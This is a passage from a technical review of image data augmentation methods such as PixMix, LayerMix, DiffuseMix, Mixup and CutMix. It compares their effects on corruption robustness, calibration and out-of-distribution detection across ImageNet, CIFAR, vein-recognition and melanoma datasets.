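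The arrangement of the steps also matters. When Huang and colleagues applied the operations one after another to a single copy instead of averaging three copies, a ResNeXt's error on corrupted images fell slightly, from 28.1% to 27.4%, but its calibration error rose from 3.8% to 13.5%. Someone tuning the method only for corruption robustness would have chosen the version with much worse calibration.

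The choice of outside pictures matters less. IPMix uses 13,000 of them, including computer-generated fractals, fractal art from DeviantArt and 4,000 feature images. Replacing these with any one of five other collections kept the error on corrupted images between 28.4% and 29.2%. Even overlapping coloured squares gave 29.1%, although they had done clearly worse than fractals in the PixMix experiments. This suggests that the pictures don't need to be structurally complex, at least when the rest of the training is as varied as in IPMix.

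*MoireDB* (2025) points out that some of PixMix's fractal art is copyrighted, which makes commercial use questionable, and proposes replacing the art with interference patterns generated from formulas.

### LayerMix

LayerMix reduces the variety of distortions within each image. The program picks one kind of distortion, such as rotation, and uses it at every stage. It then stops after one of three stages, with equal probability:

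1. It distorts the photograph.
2. It blends the result with a second distorted copy of the photograph.
3. It blends that picture with a grey-scale fractal and distorts it once more.

Only a third of the training images therefore contain a fractal. LayerMix uses the same blending methods as IPMix, but it uses addition and multiplication twice as often as the two random methods. Its distortions also include brightness, so its training overlaps with ImageNet-C.

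Ahmad and colleagues report that LayerMix has 5.2 points less error than PixMix on CIFAR-100-C. That compares it with PixMix networks they trained themselves, which did worse than the originals from Hendrycks and colleagues:

| Measure on CIFAR-100 (%) | PixMix, original | PixMix, retrained | LayerMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.7 |
| Error on corrupted images (C) | 30.5 | 35.5 | 30.3 |
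| Error on corrupted images (C-bar) | 36.7 | 41.2 | 37.9 |
| Flip probability | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Error under attack | 92.9 | 92.4 | 95.5 |
| RMS calibration error, clean images | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| RMS calibration error, corrupted images (C) | 8.1 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

LayerMix performs about as well as the original figures for PixMix on corrupted images, and is clearly better only in calibration on clean images. The retrained PixMix may have used fractals without feature visualisations, but that would explain less than half of its shortfall, because Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error of 32.3% with colour fractals alone.

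LayerMix's lead over IPMix is also small. Without the consistency loss, LayerMix's error on corrupted images was 30.3% and IPMix's was 30.8%, but IPMix did better when the loss was used. LayerMix's settings and training length both changed its error by more than its 0.5-point lead. Its error ranged from 30.2% to 31.1% across the 12 combinations of settings that Ahmad and colleagues tried, and training for 400 passes instead of 100 lowered it by 2.7 points.

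The calibration results vary more between networks. The table shows RMS calibration error on clean CIFAR-100 images, without the consistency loss.

| Network | Baseline (%) | PixMix (%) | IPMix (%) | LayerMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 40 layers | 14.24 | 7.00 | 10.31 | 5.92 |
| WideResNet, 28 layers | 9.79 | 7.24 | 9.21 | 5.83 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.99 | 7.25 | 8.37 | 6.95 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 5.50 | 6.01 | 7.55 | 6.51 |

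On the ResNeXt, all three methods made calibration worse, even though they cut the error on corrupted images from 52% to between 29% and 34%. The ResNet and ResNeXt trained for 200 passes over the data instead of 100, and their baselines were already better calibrated. The large calibration improvements reported for PixMix and its successors may therefore partly reflect the poor calibration of the 40-layer WideResNet, the network used in most of the CIFAR experiments.

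### Images edited by generative models

A diffusion model can edit a photograph according to a text prompt, which allows changes that simple distortions can't make, such as adding snow. Islam, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseMix*, use short, filter-like prompts such as "snowy", "sunset" and "watercolor art", which leave the object mostly intact. The program replaces half of the photograph with the same half of the edited version, then blends in a fractal:

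$$\tilde x = (1-\lambda)\big[M\odot x + (1-M)\odot \hat x\big] + \lambda F$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\hat x$ is the edited version, which keeps the same label, and $F$ is the fractal. $M$ is 1 on the half that stays and 0 on the other half, and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

Keeping half of the original image matters because the model sometimes produces unrealistic images. On a set of flower photographs, training only on edited versions gave 77.4% accuracy, below the baseline's 78.8%. Training on images that were half original and half edited gave 79.2%, and adding fractals raised this to 80.2%.

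On CIFAR-100, Islam and colleagues report that DiffuseMix has 28.5% error on corrupted images and 7.7% RMS calibration error, compared with 30.5% and 8.1% for PixMix. But they trained DiffuseMix with the consistency loss and copied the PixMix figures from the original paper, which didn't use that loss. The 2-point gain in robustness is about what Ahmad and colleagues got by adding the loss to PixMix or IPMix. Islam and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this comparison.

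*S²-FracMix* keeps the changes closer to the object. It finds patches that contain visually important regions, blends fractals into them, rotates the important parts and blurs the rest. It then enlarges each patch to full size and blends it with the original photograph. *InstructMixup* extends this method by using a generative model to edit the patches before training. A separate classifier checks each edited patch, and the program discards any that no longer match the label.

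Both methods blur parts of their training images, which overlaps with the test corruptions. Both also switch at random between their own procedure and Mixup, CutMix and a related method, so the complete recipes are not label-preserving, although they are described that way. This weakens the argument that unblended labels explain InstructMixup's good calibration.

S²-FracMix had an ECE of 2.8% on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 53.8%, the highest in its comparison, but that comparison included neither AugMix nor PixMix. This accuracy is equivalent to an error of 46.2%, while Huang and colleagues measured an error of 31.4% for PixMix on the same type of network, a ResNet-18. S²-FracMix is therefore far from the best available method for corruption robustness.

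### Missing tests of detection

| Method | Corruption robustness | Calibration | Out-of-distribution detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPMix | CIFAR and ImageNet | CIFAR and ImageNet | ImageNet-O only |
| DiffuseMix | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | One average for CIFAR-100 |
| LayerMix | CIFAR and ImageNet | CIFAR and ImageNet | Not tested |
| S²-FracMix | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | Not tested |
| InstructMixup | Tested | Tested | Not tested |

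Ahmad and colleagues call LayerMix the first augmentation to improve on the baseline across a range of safety measures. Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar claim about PixMix, but their measures included out-of-distribution detection, which is missing from LayerMix's.

Huang and colleagues tested detection on ImageNet-O instead of the datasets used for PixMix, with the maximum softmax probability as the detector. IPMix had an AUPR of 18.2%, compared with 17.3% for PixMix, 17.4% for AugMix and 16.2% for the baseline. The usual test mixes 2,000 ImageNet-O images with 10,000 images of known classes, so guessing would give about 16.7%, only slightly less than IPMix. The paper also reports accuracy on ImageNet-A as an anomaly detection result, but that set contains hard photographs of known classes, so it measures robustness.

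DiffuseMix is the only one of these methods with a detection result that can be compared with PixMix's CIFAR average. DiffuseMix scored 88.3%, PixMix 89.3% and the baseline 77.7%. Islam and colleagues report only the average, without separate results for noise and photographs, so it is unclear whether the gain over the baseline extends to unfamiliar objects.

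## Fifty-six ImageNet models tested with 21 detectors

Most of the detection results so far come from a single detector, usually the maximum softmax probability. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that differ only in their training. Averaged over all the detectors, only two of the 55 alternatives to the baseline network improved detection. These were AutoAugment and AugMix, and neither gained more than 0.7 points. PixMix fell slightly below the baseline, and Mixup and CutMix fell far below it. Individual detectors vary widely around these averages, and a detector that works very well on an ordinary network can fail on a network trained with blended labels.

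### The networks and the detectors

All 56 networks are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. One is the original baseline, 22 use data augmentation and 15 use adversarial training. Another seven were first trained to extract image features by comparing images with one another, ten use newer training recipes that combine several techniques, and one has fixed random filters. Krumpl and colleagues took the networks from an existing collection instead of training their own. Two of the 22 augmentation networks are probably the same network under different names, since their accuracy and calibration error agree to two decimal places.

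The eight out-of-distribution datasets include photographs similar to ImageNet's, photographs less similar to them, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and synthetic images. The last three make up three-eighths of every average, so inputs that look nothing like an ImageNet photograph have a large effect on the results.

Every detector works on a trained network without retraining it. Seven use only the network's outputs, as the maximum softmax probability does. The maximum logit score is similar, but it uses the largest logit without converting it into a probability.

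Four detectors use the features in the network's last hidden layer, just before the logits. The best known is KNN, short for k-nearest neighbours. It compares the features $f$ of a new image with those of the training images and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert f - f_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

A model might classify a teapot as a dog with 99% confidence, but KNN would still flag the image if it lay far from all the training images.

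GRAM also looks at earlier layers. For each layer, it computes how strongly every pair of features is active in the same places and records the range of each value among training images of a class. It then adds up how far a new image's values fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. If the value for one pair runs from 10 to 20 among dogs, an image predicted to be a dog adds nothing if its value is 15, and (30 − 20)/20, or 0.5, if its value is 30.

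SCALE belongs to a group of seven that combine features and outputs, along with ReAct and ASH. It multiplies all the activations $a_j$ in the last hidden layer by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top}} a_j}$$

and "top" means the largest few per cent of activations. It then computes new logits $z_k$ and uses $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ as the score. Take an invented network with four activations, of which only the largest counts as "top". A familiar image with activations of 4, 3, 3 and 2 has an $r$ of 3, so SCALE multiplies them by 20. An unfamiliar image with 9, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total but an $r$ of 1.33, and SCALE multiplies its activations by only 3.8. The method relies on familiar images activating many features fairly evenly.

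Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors that have adjustable settings for each network, using held-out familiar and unfamiliar images, so settings chosen for ordinary networks can't explain the failures.

### Accuracy, calibration and detection

The AUROC and FPR95 in this table are averages over all 21 detectors and eight datasets.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Mean AUROC (%) | Mean FPR95 (%) |
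|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19 | 3.62 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 2.74 | 89.54 | 40.22 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.43 | 1.49 | 88.07 | 44.60 |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 78.18 | 2.19 | 87.29 | 46.45 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 2.94 | 88.14 | 45.87 |
| NoisyMix | 77.14 | 12.92 | 86.41 | 50.67 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 | 58.89 |

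Each row describes a single network, so small differences in AUROC may be due to chance. The adversarial group gives a rough estimate of this variation. One of its networks was trained with an attack strength of zero, and three others with attacks so weak that their training was nearly ordinary. These four scored between 88.4% and 88.9%, up to 0.7 points below the baseline. AugMix's lead of 0.65 points is no larger, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. PixMix scored 1.0 point below the baseline after 90 passes and 1.8 points below after 180, which is harder to attribute to chance and contrasts with the 6-point gain in the original PixMix experiments. Small differences also depend on the metric. Seven networks beat the baseline by FPR95, compared with two by AUROC.

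Both PixMix networks were better calibrated than the baseline but worse at detection. Across the 56 networks, Krumpl and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation between ECE and AUROC (−0.17), and they found none among the augmentation networks. Very poor calibration is still a warning sign, since the four augmentation networks with the highest ECE are among the five with the lowest AUROC. The fifth, which was trained on heavy noise, had an ECE of 1.8%, so good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection.

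Mixup's ECE of 20.4% is far above the RMS calibration error of 5.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for a Mixup network on ImageNet. For the same network and bins, RMS calibration error can't be lower than ECE, so the two networks were probably trained differently, either in how strongly images were blended or in some other way.

#### The limits of accuracy as a guide

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were not consistently better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although researchers often assume they are. Detection improved with accuracy up to the baseline's 76.2% and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 in the lower range, −0.08 in the upper range and 0.04 overall.

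The rise comes mostly from adversarial training. As the attacks used in training got stronger, accuracy fell as low as 54.6% and AUROC as low as 70.6%. This may mean only that strong adversarial training damages both. A network trained entirely on restyled images had a higher AUROC than an adversarially trained network (84.7% versus 79.9%), despite its lower accuracy (60.2% versus 62.9%).

The correlation is weak, but the decline is large for some networks. The most accurate network, at 80.9%, had an AUROC of 74.3%. It was trained with the second recipe from TorchVision, a widely used library of image networks, which includes Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. Its ECE was 41.3%, and more than half of that must be underconfidence, because the network was wrong on only 19.1% of images.

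Networks with almost the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. Eight of the 56 have accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7%, but their AUROCs range from 79.0% to 89.7%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing a training method for detection.

### How much depends on the pairing

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) compared TorchVision's original ResNet-50 with the newer one. On the original network, the maximum logit score had a higher AUROC than KNN, at 83.0% against 80.6%. On the newer network, KNN did better because it fell only to 79.9%, while the logit score fell to 72.8%.

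Krumpl and colleagues measured the size of this effect with an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in AUROC among their possible sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Type of unfamiliar data | 34.2 |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1 |
| Network alone | 9.7 |
| Detector alone | 7.1 |
| Pairing of detector and type of data | 5.3 |
| Pairing of network and type of data | 3.4 |
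| Combination of all three | 8.7 |
| Unexplained | 10.6 |

The pairing of network and detector explains more of the variation than the network and the detector do separately, so detectors gain or lose different amounts when the network changes. The type of data has a large share mostly because near-OOD images are hard. Without those images, its share drops to about 7%, and the share for the pairing rises to about a third.

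These percentages describe this collection of networks, a quarter of which used adversarial training. Several of the newer recipes also change a network's features drastically. The pairing may well matter less among mild augmentations such as AugMix and AutoAugment.

An earlier ImageNet study, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), reported the same effect. The gradient-based detector GradNorm beat the ViM detector on a network trained with added Gaussian and speckle noise but did worse than ViM on one trained with AutoAugment.

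#### Specialists and generalists

When Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors separately for each network, SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2, followed by GRAM with 6.5. SCALE's results varied much more between networks than GRAM's, which averaged only 1.7 points below its score on the baseline network. Like ReAct and ASH, SCALE did best or nearly best on the baseline, probably because its developers designed and tested it on networks of that kind.

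GRAM's rank also depends on the implementation. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it was one of the weakest detectors, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7% on the ordinary ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which follows the original method more closely and includes the earlier layers.

The detectors also differ in how they treat familiar images that the network misclassifies. The table gives averages across the networks.

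| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified against unfamiliar (%) | AUROC, misclassified against unfamiliar (%) | AUROC, correctly classified against misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

The softmax score often fails to distinguish difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This matters for robustness because a network misclassifies more images when they are blurred or noisy. GRAM avoids this problem but detects the network's mistakes no better than chance. A system that needs to catch both mistakes and unfamiliar objects would have to combine GRAM with another score.

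### How strong regularisation weakens detectors

Krumpl and colleagues examined the last hidden layer of four networks to find out why detection got worse. The detection figures use iNaturalist photographs as the unfamiliar images.

| Measure | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix | TorchVision's newer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the features (baseline = 100) | 100 | 57 | 32 | 24 |
| Average length of the feature vectors (baseline = 100) | 100 | 76 | 48 | 34 |
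| FPR95, maximum logit (%) | 30.6 | 57.7 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| FPR95, ReAct (%) | 16.8 | 40.5 | 58.5 | 88.6 |

The features shrink from left to right, and detection gets worse in the same order. The largest logits also fall within a narrower range, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. ReAct's detection worsens most because it caps unusually high activations, and these no longer follow the pattern the method relies on.

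SCALE has a similar weakness. The newer TorchVision network has more than a hundred times the baseline's share of near-zero activations. If the familiar image in the invented example had activations of 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, its $r$ would fall to 1.2, and SCALE would multiply its activations by 3.3, less than the 3.8 for the unfamiliar image.

"Compression" only partly describes these changes, because the features became smaller and sparser without always losing dimensions. Krumpl and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions the features use. That number fell by about a quarter with Mixup and by a seventh with CutMix, but doubled with the newer recipe.

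#### Shrinking familiar logits more than unfamiliar ones

Smaller features don't harm detection by themselves, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. According to Xiong and colleagues, detection gets worse because the largest logits shrink more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

Let $s_i$ and $s_o$ be the largest logits of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, both positive, and let $r_i$ and $r_o$ be the proportions by which a training technique reduces them. The familiar image still ranks higher only if

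$$(1-r_i)\,s_i \ \ge\ (1-r_o)\,s_o, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i \ \ge\ \frac{1-r_o}{1-r_i}\,s_o$$

If the familiar image's logit falls by 50% and the unfamiliar image's by 30%, the familiar logit stays higher only if it started more than 40% higher. Logits of 20 and 15, for example, would become 10 and 10.5, which reverses their order.

To find out which techniques have this effect, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and added one technique at a time. Mixup and label smoothing reduced the largest logits, especially for familiar images, and clearly harmed detection with the maximum logit score. Mixup lowered the AUROC from 87.0% to 84.0%. Two augmentations that change only the image, random patch erasing and random distortion, had little effect on the logits or detection. Longer training and changes to weight decay also had little effect. With KNN, no technique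 changed the AUROC by more than about one percentage point.

This is stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of released networks, which usually differ in several ways. It suggests that softened labels are the main problem, since label smoothing does similar damage without altering the images. RegMixup, which also trains on clean images with their full labels, reached 87.0%, the same as ordinary training.

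Much of the damage was easy to repair. Xiong and colleagues kept the features of TorchVision's newer ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer, without Mixup or label smoothing. The AUROC of the maximum logit score rose from 72.8% to 83.1%, level with the original network, while accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.3%. Retraining on 10% of the training images gave most of the benefit. But FPR95 was still 63.1%, against 53.0% for the original network, so some of the damage lies in the features.

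They also trained networks from scratch with a version of Mixup that adds a loss term to keep the logits of clean images above those of blended ones. After the same repair to the last layer, the maximum logit score had an AUROC of 84.8% on ImageNet, 1.8 points above the original network's, and accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Mixup can therefore be compatible with good detection if training separates clean images from blends.

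PixMix's loss of 1 to 2 points has no clear explanation. Softened labels can't explain it, because PixMix keeps the original label and its networks are well calibrated. Krumpl and colleagues did not include PixMix in their analysis of features.

### The OpenOOD results for the same networks

Zhang and colleagues concluded in OpenOOD v1.5 that augmentations help detection, especially when combined with powerful detectors. Yang and colleagues had called augmentation the most effective type of method in the first version of the benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues' averages seem to contradict this. Yet at least five of the augmentation networks are probably the same in OpenOOD v1.5 and the 2026 study, because their accuracies agree to within 0.02 points.

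The next table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each augmentation in OpenOOD v1.5. RandAugment applies random distortions, DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through altered image-processing networks, and StyleAugment repaints them in other styles.

| Training | Softmax, near | Softmax, far | ReAct, near | ReAct, far | ASH, near | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
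| AugMix | +1.5 | +1.4 | +2.6 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.3 |
| PixMix | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.7 | −2.1 | +0.8 | −3.6 |
| RegMixup | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.3 | −1.2 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| RandAugment | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| DeepAugment | +0.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | −1.6 | +1.0 | −1.8 |
| StyleAugment | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.7 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The optimistic conclusion holds for near-OOD images, where nearly all the changes are gains. On far-OOD images, the more powerful detectors did worse with every augmentation except AugMix. ReAct and ASH already scored about 94% and 96% on these images with the ordinary network, so there was little room for improvement. Adding 18 more detectors, plus digits, clothing and synthetic images, could easily turn this mix of small gains and losses into an average slightly below the baseline.

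Results also depend on the choice of augmentations. Zhang and colleagues tested RegMixup but not plain Mixup or CutMix, which did far worse than the others in 2026. Even RegMixup lowered ASH's near-OOD AUROC on the 200-class version of ImageNet from 82.4% to 79.4%, although it raised the softmax detector's from 83.3% to 84.1%.

#### Adding altered images of familiar classes

The full-spectrum test also requires detectors to accept corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes. On ImageNet, this lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most methods by more than 10 points. The test also measures the robustness of the same networks, which the 2026 study did not do. The accuracy column below covers both ordinary and altered images of the known classes.

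| Training | Accuracy (%) | Softmax, near (%) | Softmax, far (%) | SHE, near (%) | SHE, far (%) | GradNorm, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.4 | 60.8 | 72.3 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| AugMix | 57.5 | 63.1 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 83.1 | 81.3 |
| PixMix | 57.3 | 62.5 | 73.5 | 65.0 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| RegMixup | 55.6 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| RandAugment | 55.6 | 61.4 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
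| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 78.9 | 76.3 |
| StyleAugment | 55.4 | 62.1 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |

With the softmax detector, the networks rank in almost the same order by near-OOD AUROC as by accuracy, with only StyleAugment out of place. This would be expected if robust networks stay confident on altered pictures of known classes. Robustness and detection improved together in this test.

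The gains are still small, and the task remains hard. The best near-OOD score with the softmax detector was 63.5%. The gains also depend on the detector, as in the standard test. PixMix raised SHE's near-OOD score by 3.8 points but lowered GradNorm's far-OOD score by 13.5.

### CutMix in 2019, 2022 and 2026

CutMix shows most clearly how much the choice of test can affect the conclusion. Chun and colleagues found in 2019 that it was the best method in their comparison for detecting unfamiliar images, but later studies found the opposite. The next table gives the AUROC for the 2019 experiment, taken from the original CutMix paper.

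| | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Chun and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues | Krumpl and colleagues |
| Familiar images | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Network | PyramidNet-200 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 |
| Detector | Maximum softmax probability | Best of several scores | Average of 21 |
| Unfamiliar images | Five photograph sets, two noise sets | House numbers | Eight sets, near to synthetic |
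| Baseline AUROC (%) | 87.3 | 96.0 | 89.1 |
| CutMix AUROC (%) | 94.4 | 92.3 | 79.7 |

These studies use different datasets, networks, detectors and out-of-distribution images, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the reversal. The comparison can still provide evidence for or against some explanations.

Some of the seven test sets used in 2019 were too easy. Two were pure noise, and two others were shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts make detection trivial. CutMix may have helped the network detect artefacts more than unfamiliar objects. But it also improved detection on cropped versions of the same collections, so artefacts from shrinking probably don't explain all of the improvement.

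The change of detector probably made CutMix look worse in 2026, since the average includes ReAct, SCALE and others that depend on ordinary activation patterns. But it can't be the only reason, because CutMix also more than doubled the FPR95 on iNaturalist with the maximum logit score, which is nearly as simple as the 2019 detector. Krumpl and colleagues don't separately report CutMix's result with the softmax score, which would be the fairest comparison with 2019.

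The difference may also be related to calibration. With CutMix, ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.9% for the CIFAR-100 network but rose from 3.6% to 18.8% for the ImageNet network. Blended labels may have corrected the CIFAR-100 network's overconfidence and made the ImageNet network, which was already fairly well calibrated, badly underconfident. Image size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Pinto and colleagues' result shows that CutMix can harm detection on CIFAR too.

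The benefit found in 2019 disappeared in the same study when Chun and colleagues added ShakeDrop. The 2026 result is a better guide for an ImageNet network because it covers more detectors and uses unfamiliar images that are harder to detect.

### One architecture and no corrupted images

Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50 to rule out differences in network design, so their results may not apply to other designs. As a check, they also tested four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the baseline ResNet-50 but not better at detection. KNN and GRAM again performed well, while detectors that reshape activations did much worse. Zhang and colleagues had also found that ReAct and ASH, the two best detectors on an ordinary ResNet-50, lost much of their advantage on transformers. Four transformers with very different training are too few to show whether AugMix or CutMix would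 affect transformers the same way they affect ResNet-50.

The 56 networks also differ in more than their augmentations, so comparing any two rows of the table means comparing complete training recipes. Training lasted 270 epochs with AutoAugment and 180 with AugMix, and different teams produced the networks with their own settings.

The study also measured accuracy and calibration only on clean images. For AugMix and PixMix, earlier papers provide some of the missing results, since the released networks appear to be the same. In those papers, both methods lowered mCE by about 12 points. Combined with the 2026 figures, these results suggest that AugMix is better than the baseline in robustness and calibration and at least as good in average detection. PixMix is more robust and better calibrated than the baseline but slightly worse at detection.

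## Do the gains carry over to veins, skin lesions and text?

The gains carry over only in part. On vein images, some simple distortions improve both robustness and calibration, but Mixup makes networks much more accurate on corrupted images and far worse calibrated. On skin lesions and text, augmentation usually lowers ECE, though in the text studies temperature scaling often lowers it more. No study of these kinds of data appears to measure robustness, calibration and OOD detection together.

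### Vein recognition

A vein scanner photographs a palm or finger in near-infrared light. Blood absorbs this light, so the veins appear as thin dark lines, and a network identifies the person by how the lines run and branch. Public vein datasets are small, so augmentation is attractive. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods on three palm datasets and two finger datasets, using seven network designs trained from scratch. Fifteen methods alter a single image, ten combine several images, and five change only the labels or the loss.

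In the robustness tests, accuracy collapsed even at the mildest usual severity of the 19 corruptions, so Li and colleagues added two weaker levels. Their PGD attack was also weaker, changing each pixel by at most 0.2/255, a tenth of the limit in the *PixMix* experiments. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on two palm datasets, VERA220 (five training images per person) and TJU600 (ten), with corrupted images at the weakest level.

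| Training | VERA220 accuracy (%) | VERA220 corrupted accuracy (%) | VERA220 ECE (%) | TJU600 accuracy (%) | TJU600 corrupted accuracy (%) | TJU600 ECE (%) | TJU600 accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 71.5 | 69.6 | 4.1 | 85.6 | 77.0 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| AutoAugment | 80.8 | 75.4 | 1.9 | 88.3 | 77.1 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| KeepAugment | 74.4 | 70.5 | 2.3 | 85.2 | 76.1 | 8.1 | 26.6 |
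| TrivialAugment | 87.4 | 84.0 | 5.9 | 89.2 | 82.7 | 9.9 | 42.1 |
| Mixup | 95.3 | 85.5 | 31.3 | 93.9 | 88.7 | 33.8 | 4.9 |
| CutMix | 84.7 | 76.3 | 21.2 | 93.0 | 83.1 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| Label smoothing | 82.6 | 76.5 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 89.5 | 47.9 | 70.4 |

Li and colleagues highlight ECEs of 1.9% for AutoAugment and 2.3% for KeepAugment, which distorts an image but protects its most informative regions. They conclude that single-image methods can improve a vein classifier's calibration. Their conclusion holds for this network on VERA220, although only five of the 15 single-image methods beat the unaugmented network there. On TJU600, AutoAugment and KeepAugment both did worse than the unaugmented network.

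Their full results cover 19 combinations of network and dataset. AutoAugment lowered ECE in 15 of them and KeepAugment in 12, so AutoAugment's benefit is fairly dependable and KeepAugment's much less so. Mixup raised ECE in all 19. The other mixing methods were less consistent. CutMix, for instance, lowered the ECE of a small vision transformer on TJU600 from 16.8% to 8.9%, perhaps because that network, at 62% accuracy, was already overconfident.

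AutoAugment's robustness gain also disappeared at the strongest of the three corruption levels on VERA220. Its accuracy there was 45.1%, below the unaugmented network's 46.7%, even though it was 9 points more accurate on clean images. TrivialAugment, which applies one random distortion at a random strength, still had the highest accuracy, at 55.5%.

When Li and colleagues blanked out up to half of each image, networks trained with Cutout, CutMix or PuzzleMix held their accuracy best. All three methods hide or replace parts of the training images, so these networks had trained on similar images.

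The combination of AutoAugment, PuzzleMix and label smoothing had the highest accuracy on VERA220, at 98.0%. Li and colleagues report only recognition scores for such combinations. PuzzleMix and label smoothing had ECEs of 29.7% and 38.4% on this dataset when used separately, so the combined network may also be poorly calibrated.

The benchmark does not test OOD detection, which here would mean noticing a stranger whose hand was not in the training data. Its verification test checks whether the system accepts genuine users and rejects impostors, but the impostors are other people from the training set. Mixup cut the error rate in this test from 5.2% to 0.9% on VERA220. However, a network can learn to tell known people apart without learning to recognise an unknown one. PixMix's tiny gain on new kinds of scene in Places365 is a reason not to assume that the network can also recognise strangers.

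### Does blending destroy the vein pattern?

An equal blend of a dog photo and a cat photo still shows most of both animals, but an equal blend of two palm images overlays two sets of veins. Where veins from different hands cross, they can look like a branch point that neither person has, and faint veins at half their contrast may disappear into the background. The label is still 50% for each person, although the image may now match neither. CutMix also cuts veins off at the edge of the patch, and it sets the label by the patch's area even though the patch may contain few veins.

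Li and colleagues suggest that augmentations designed for ordinary photographs can disrupt fine vein structure in this way. They did not test whether this disruption explains Mixup's poor calibration, and some of their results are evidence against it being the main cause.

Mixup's poor calibration on VERA220 probably comes from its softened labels. Blending the images is unlikely to have removed what identifies a person, because Mixup raised accuracy from 71.5% to 95.3%. Label smoothing also softens labels but leaves every image intact, and its calibration was even worse than Mixup's. The direction of the error also suggests that softened labels are the cause. Li and colleagues describe many of the mixing methods as overconfident, but a network that is right 95.3% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4.7 points on average. At least 26 of Mixup's 31 points of ECE must therefore be underconfidence,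 which is the usual result of training on blended labels.

Thulasidasan and colleagues ran a test that blends the images but not the labels. Repeating it on vein images could distinguish between the two explanations. If calibration stayed poor, damage to the lines would be the more likely cause.

Label damage is a more plausible explanation for flips. Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but a mirrored palm has a vein pattern that its owner doesn't have. Flipping lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on all five datasets. Li and colleagues say that geometric changes in general consistently reduce performance, but rotation raised the same network's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.2% on the finger dataset SDUMLA-HMT. Fingers probably lie at different angles in that scanner, so a rotated image still looks like one the scanner might produce.

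Results also differ between the two finger-vein datasets. Mixup lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.5% to 79.9% on SDUMLA-HMT but raised it from 38.5% to 86.8% on FV-USM.

### Melanoma

May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, used the 33,126 labelled skin images of the SIIM-ISIC 2020 dataset, in which benign images outnumber melanomas by about 55 to 1. They fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 and the larger B2, on 80% of the images. Each augmentation altered only a random part of the training set. AUC here is the AUROC for telling melanomas from benign images.

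| Training | B0 AUC (%) | B0 ECE (%) | B2 AUC (%) | B2 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 88.1 | 5.0 | 88.4 | 2.1 |
| CutMix | 89.4 | 2.6 | 88.2 | 1.8 |
| Mixup | 87.9 | 2.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| RandAugment | 86.6 | 2.1 | 87.6 | 1.8 |
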